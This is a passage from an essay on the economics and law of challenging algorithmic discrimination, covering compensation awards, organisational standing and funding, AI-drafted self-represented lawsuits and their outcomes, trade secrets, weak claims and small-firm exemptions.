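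The award can easily exceed the harm. If a lost interview was worth $5,000 on average, the 300 applicants lost $1.5 million, or about $205 for each of the 7,300. Payments of $1,000 each would cost the company $7.3 million if everybody claimed, but would roughly match the harm if one in five did.

Easy compensation also attracts people who don't want the job. German employers complained for years about applicants who answered badly worded advertisements just to sue over them. In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that someone who applies only to claim compensation has no protection. Employers who rely on that ruling have to prove the applicant's motive, which brings back some of the cost of litigation.

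### Standing and public money for organisations

An organisation can take on C and L for the person it represents. Unlike her, it can also count a ruling's benefits to thousands of later applicants, because helping them is part of its purpose. It is therefore well placed to seek the first ruling on a vague term, if the law allows it to sue. That has become harder in the United States since the appeals court in CoreLogic denied the Fair Housing Center standing. In Europe, the Court of Justice ruled in 2008 that Belgium's equality body could act against an employer who had said publicly that he wouldn't hire Moroccans, even though no rejected applicant had come forward.

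Public money has paid for at least one AI dispute. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Britain, lost access to his Uber Eats account in 2021 after the company's face check repeatedly failed to recognise him. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission and a drivers' union supported his claim. Uber settled with him in March 2024, before the final hearing, so he received money but no tribunal ruled on the software. The claimant usually decides whether to settle, even when an organisation funds the case.

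Two EU directives required member states to give their equality bodies adequate resources and a role in court cases by June 2026. But governments can cut public funding quickly. In February 2025 the US housing department cancelled dozens of grants to private fair housing groups like the one that helped Arroyo.

### Lawsuits drafted with AI

AI tools may lower C without any change in the law, and more Americans are suing without lawyers. Self-represented people filed about 23,000 new federal suits a year between 2005 and 2022, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). They filed 41,490 in 2025 and 29,323 in 2026 by May. Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' suits, and found that the self-represented share rose from its long-term level of 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year.

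Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that these figures can't prove AI caused the rise. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked for signs of AI in the complaints themselves, mainly in civil rights and other statutory cases. After correcting for false positives, 13.9% of recent complaints not written on standard forms appeared to be AI-drafted. At the old rate, there would be about a third fewer self-represented suits today, so either the method misses a lot of AI help or something else is also pushing people into court. Stanford researchers found heavier use in state courts, with signs of AI in more than a third of this year's civil suits, excluding debt collection, in two California counties, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026).

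The rise in suits hasn't led to more wins. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* reports that self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time before these tools existed. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy says that a win is still very rare, and the article cites data suggesting that courts dismiss AI-drafted suits earlier and more often. This may be partly because the cases are weaker, since people with strong, valuable claims can usually find a lawyer.

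Shah and Levy found that the growth was in cases built on formulaic documents, with none in more complex ones. Among challenges to algorithms, a claim over a missing consent form or an error in a credit report is close to the formulaic kind, while a claim that a hiring model has an unjustified effect on older women is more complex. Self-represented employment suits rose by 49% in 2025, according to TechRound's *AI Gave Everyone a Lawyer. Now the Courts Are Drowning*, but that total covers every kind of workplace dispute.

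Suppose AI help cut the rejected applicant's costs from $60,000 to $5,000. If her chance of winning stayed at 0.4, the case would be worth $7,000 to her on average. If she couldn't get the employer's records and her chance fell to 0.04, she would lose $3,800 on average. A model can draft a request for the records but can't make the employer hand them over. Once she has them, the model could calculate impact ratios, rerun the scoring with different settings and do much of the work she would otherwise pay an expert for, although a person may still have to defend the method in court.

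AI could also help her gather evidence without the employer's cooperation. Wendy Pincus exposed iTutorGroup's alleged age limit with two applications, and software could prepare hundreds of pairs that differ only in birth date. But employers would have to process all of them, and many websites' terms forbid false applications.

### Trade secrets, weak claims and small firms

Companies worry that a competitor could use a lawsuit to obtain their methods. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts can limit who sees a document or attends a hearing, much as courts and regulators now review secrets under the GDPR. A company that ignores a disclosure order faces a presumption against it, whereas Dun & Bradstreet could delay for years after losing to CK. Other claimants can't reuse confidential documents and must ask for them again, but the EU will at least publish final appeal judgments under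 the directive in a free database.

AI drafting has strengthened the complaint about weak claims. Lawyers for mortgage companies describe suits full of fabricated citations and debunked arguments (Lee 2026, *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*). A suit that costs almost nothing to write can still cost thousands of dollars to answer, and Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits* advises companies to assess such cases early to control the expense. Some companies will pay to settle a bad claim. Presumptions would make this worse if they applied automatically, which is a good reason for the directive to require that a claim be plausible before anyone has to disclose anything. But an applicant with a good claim and no information may also fail that test. One-way fee shifting encourages weak claims less than critics suggest, because a claimant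 who loses still bears her own costs.

Small firms have the strongest objection. A large developer can spread the cost of document searches and occasional mistaken verdicts over thousands of customers, but a company with ten employees can't. The directive lets a manufacturer agree not to pass a claim on to the small company that supplied its software component. The injured person can still sue the supplier directly, and member states may not cap what the supplier owes. Title VII instead exempts employers with fewer than 15 workers, so an applicant rejected by such an employer's software has to rely on state or local law, if there is any.
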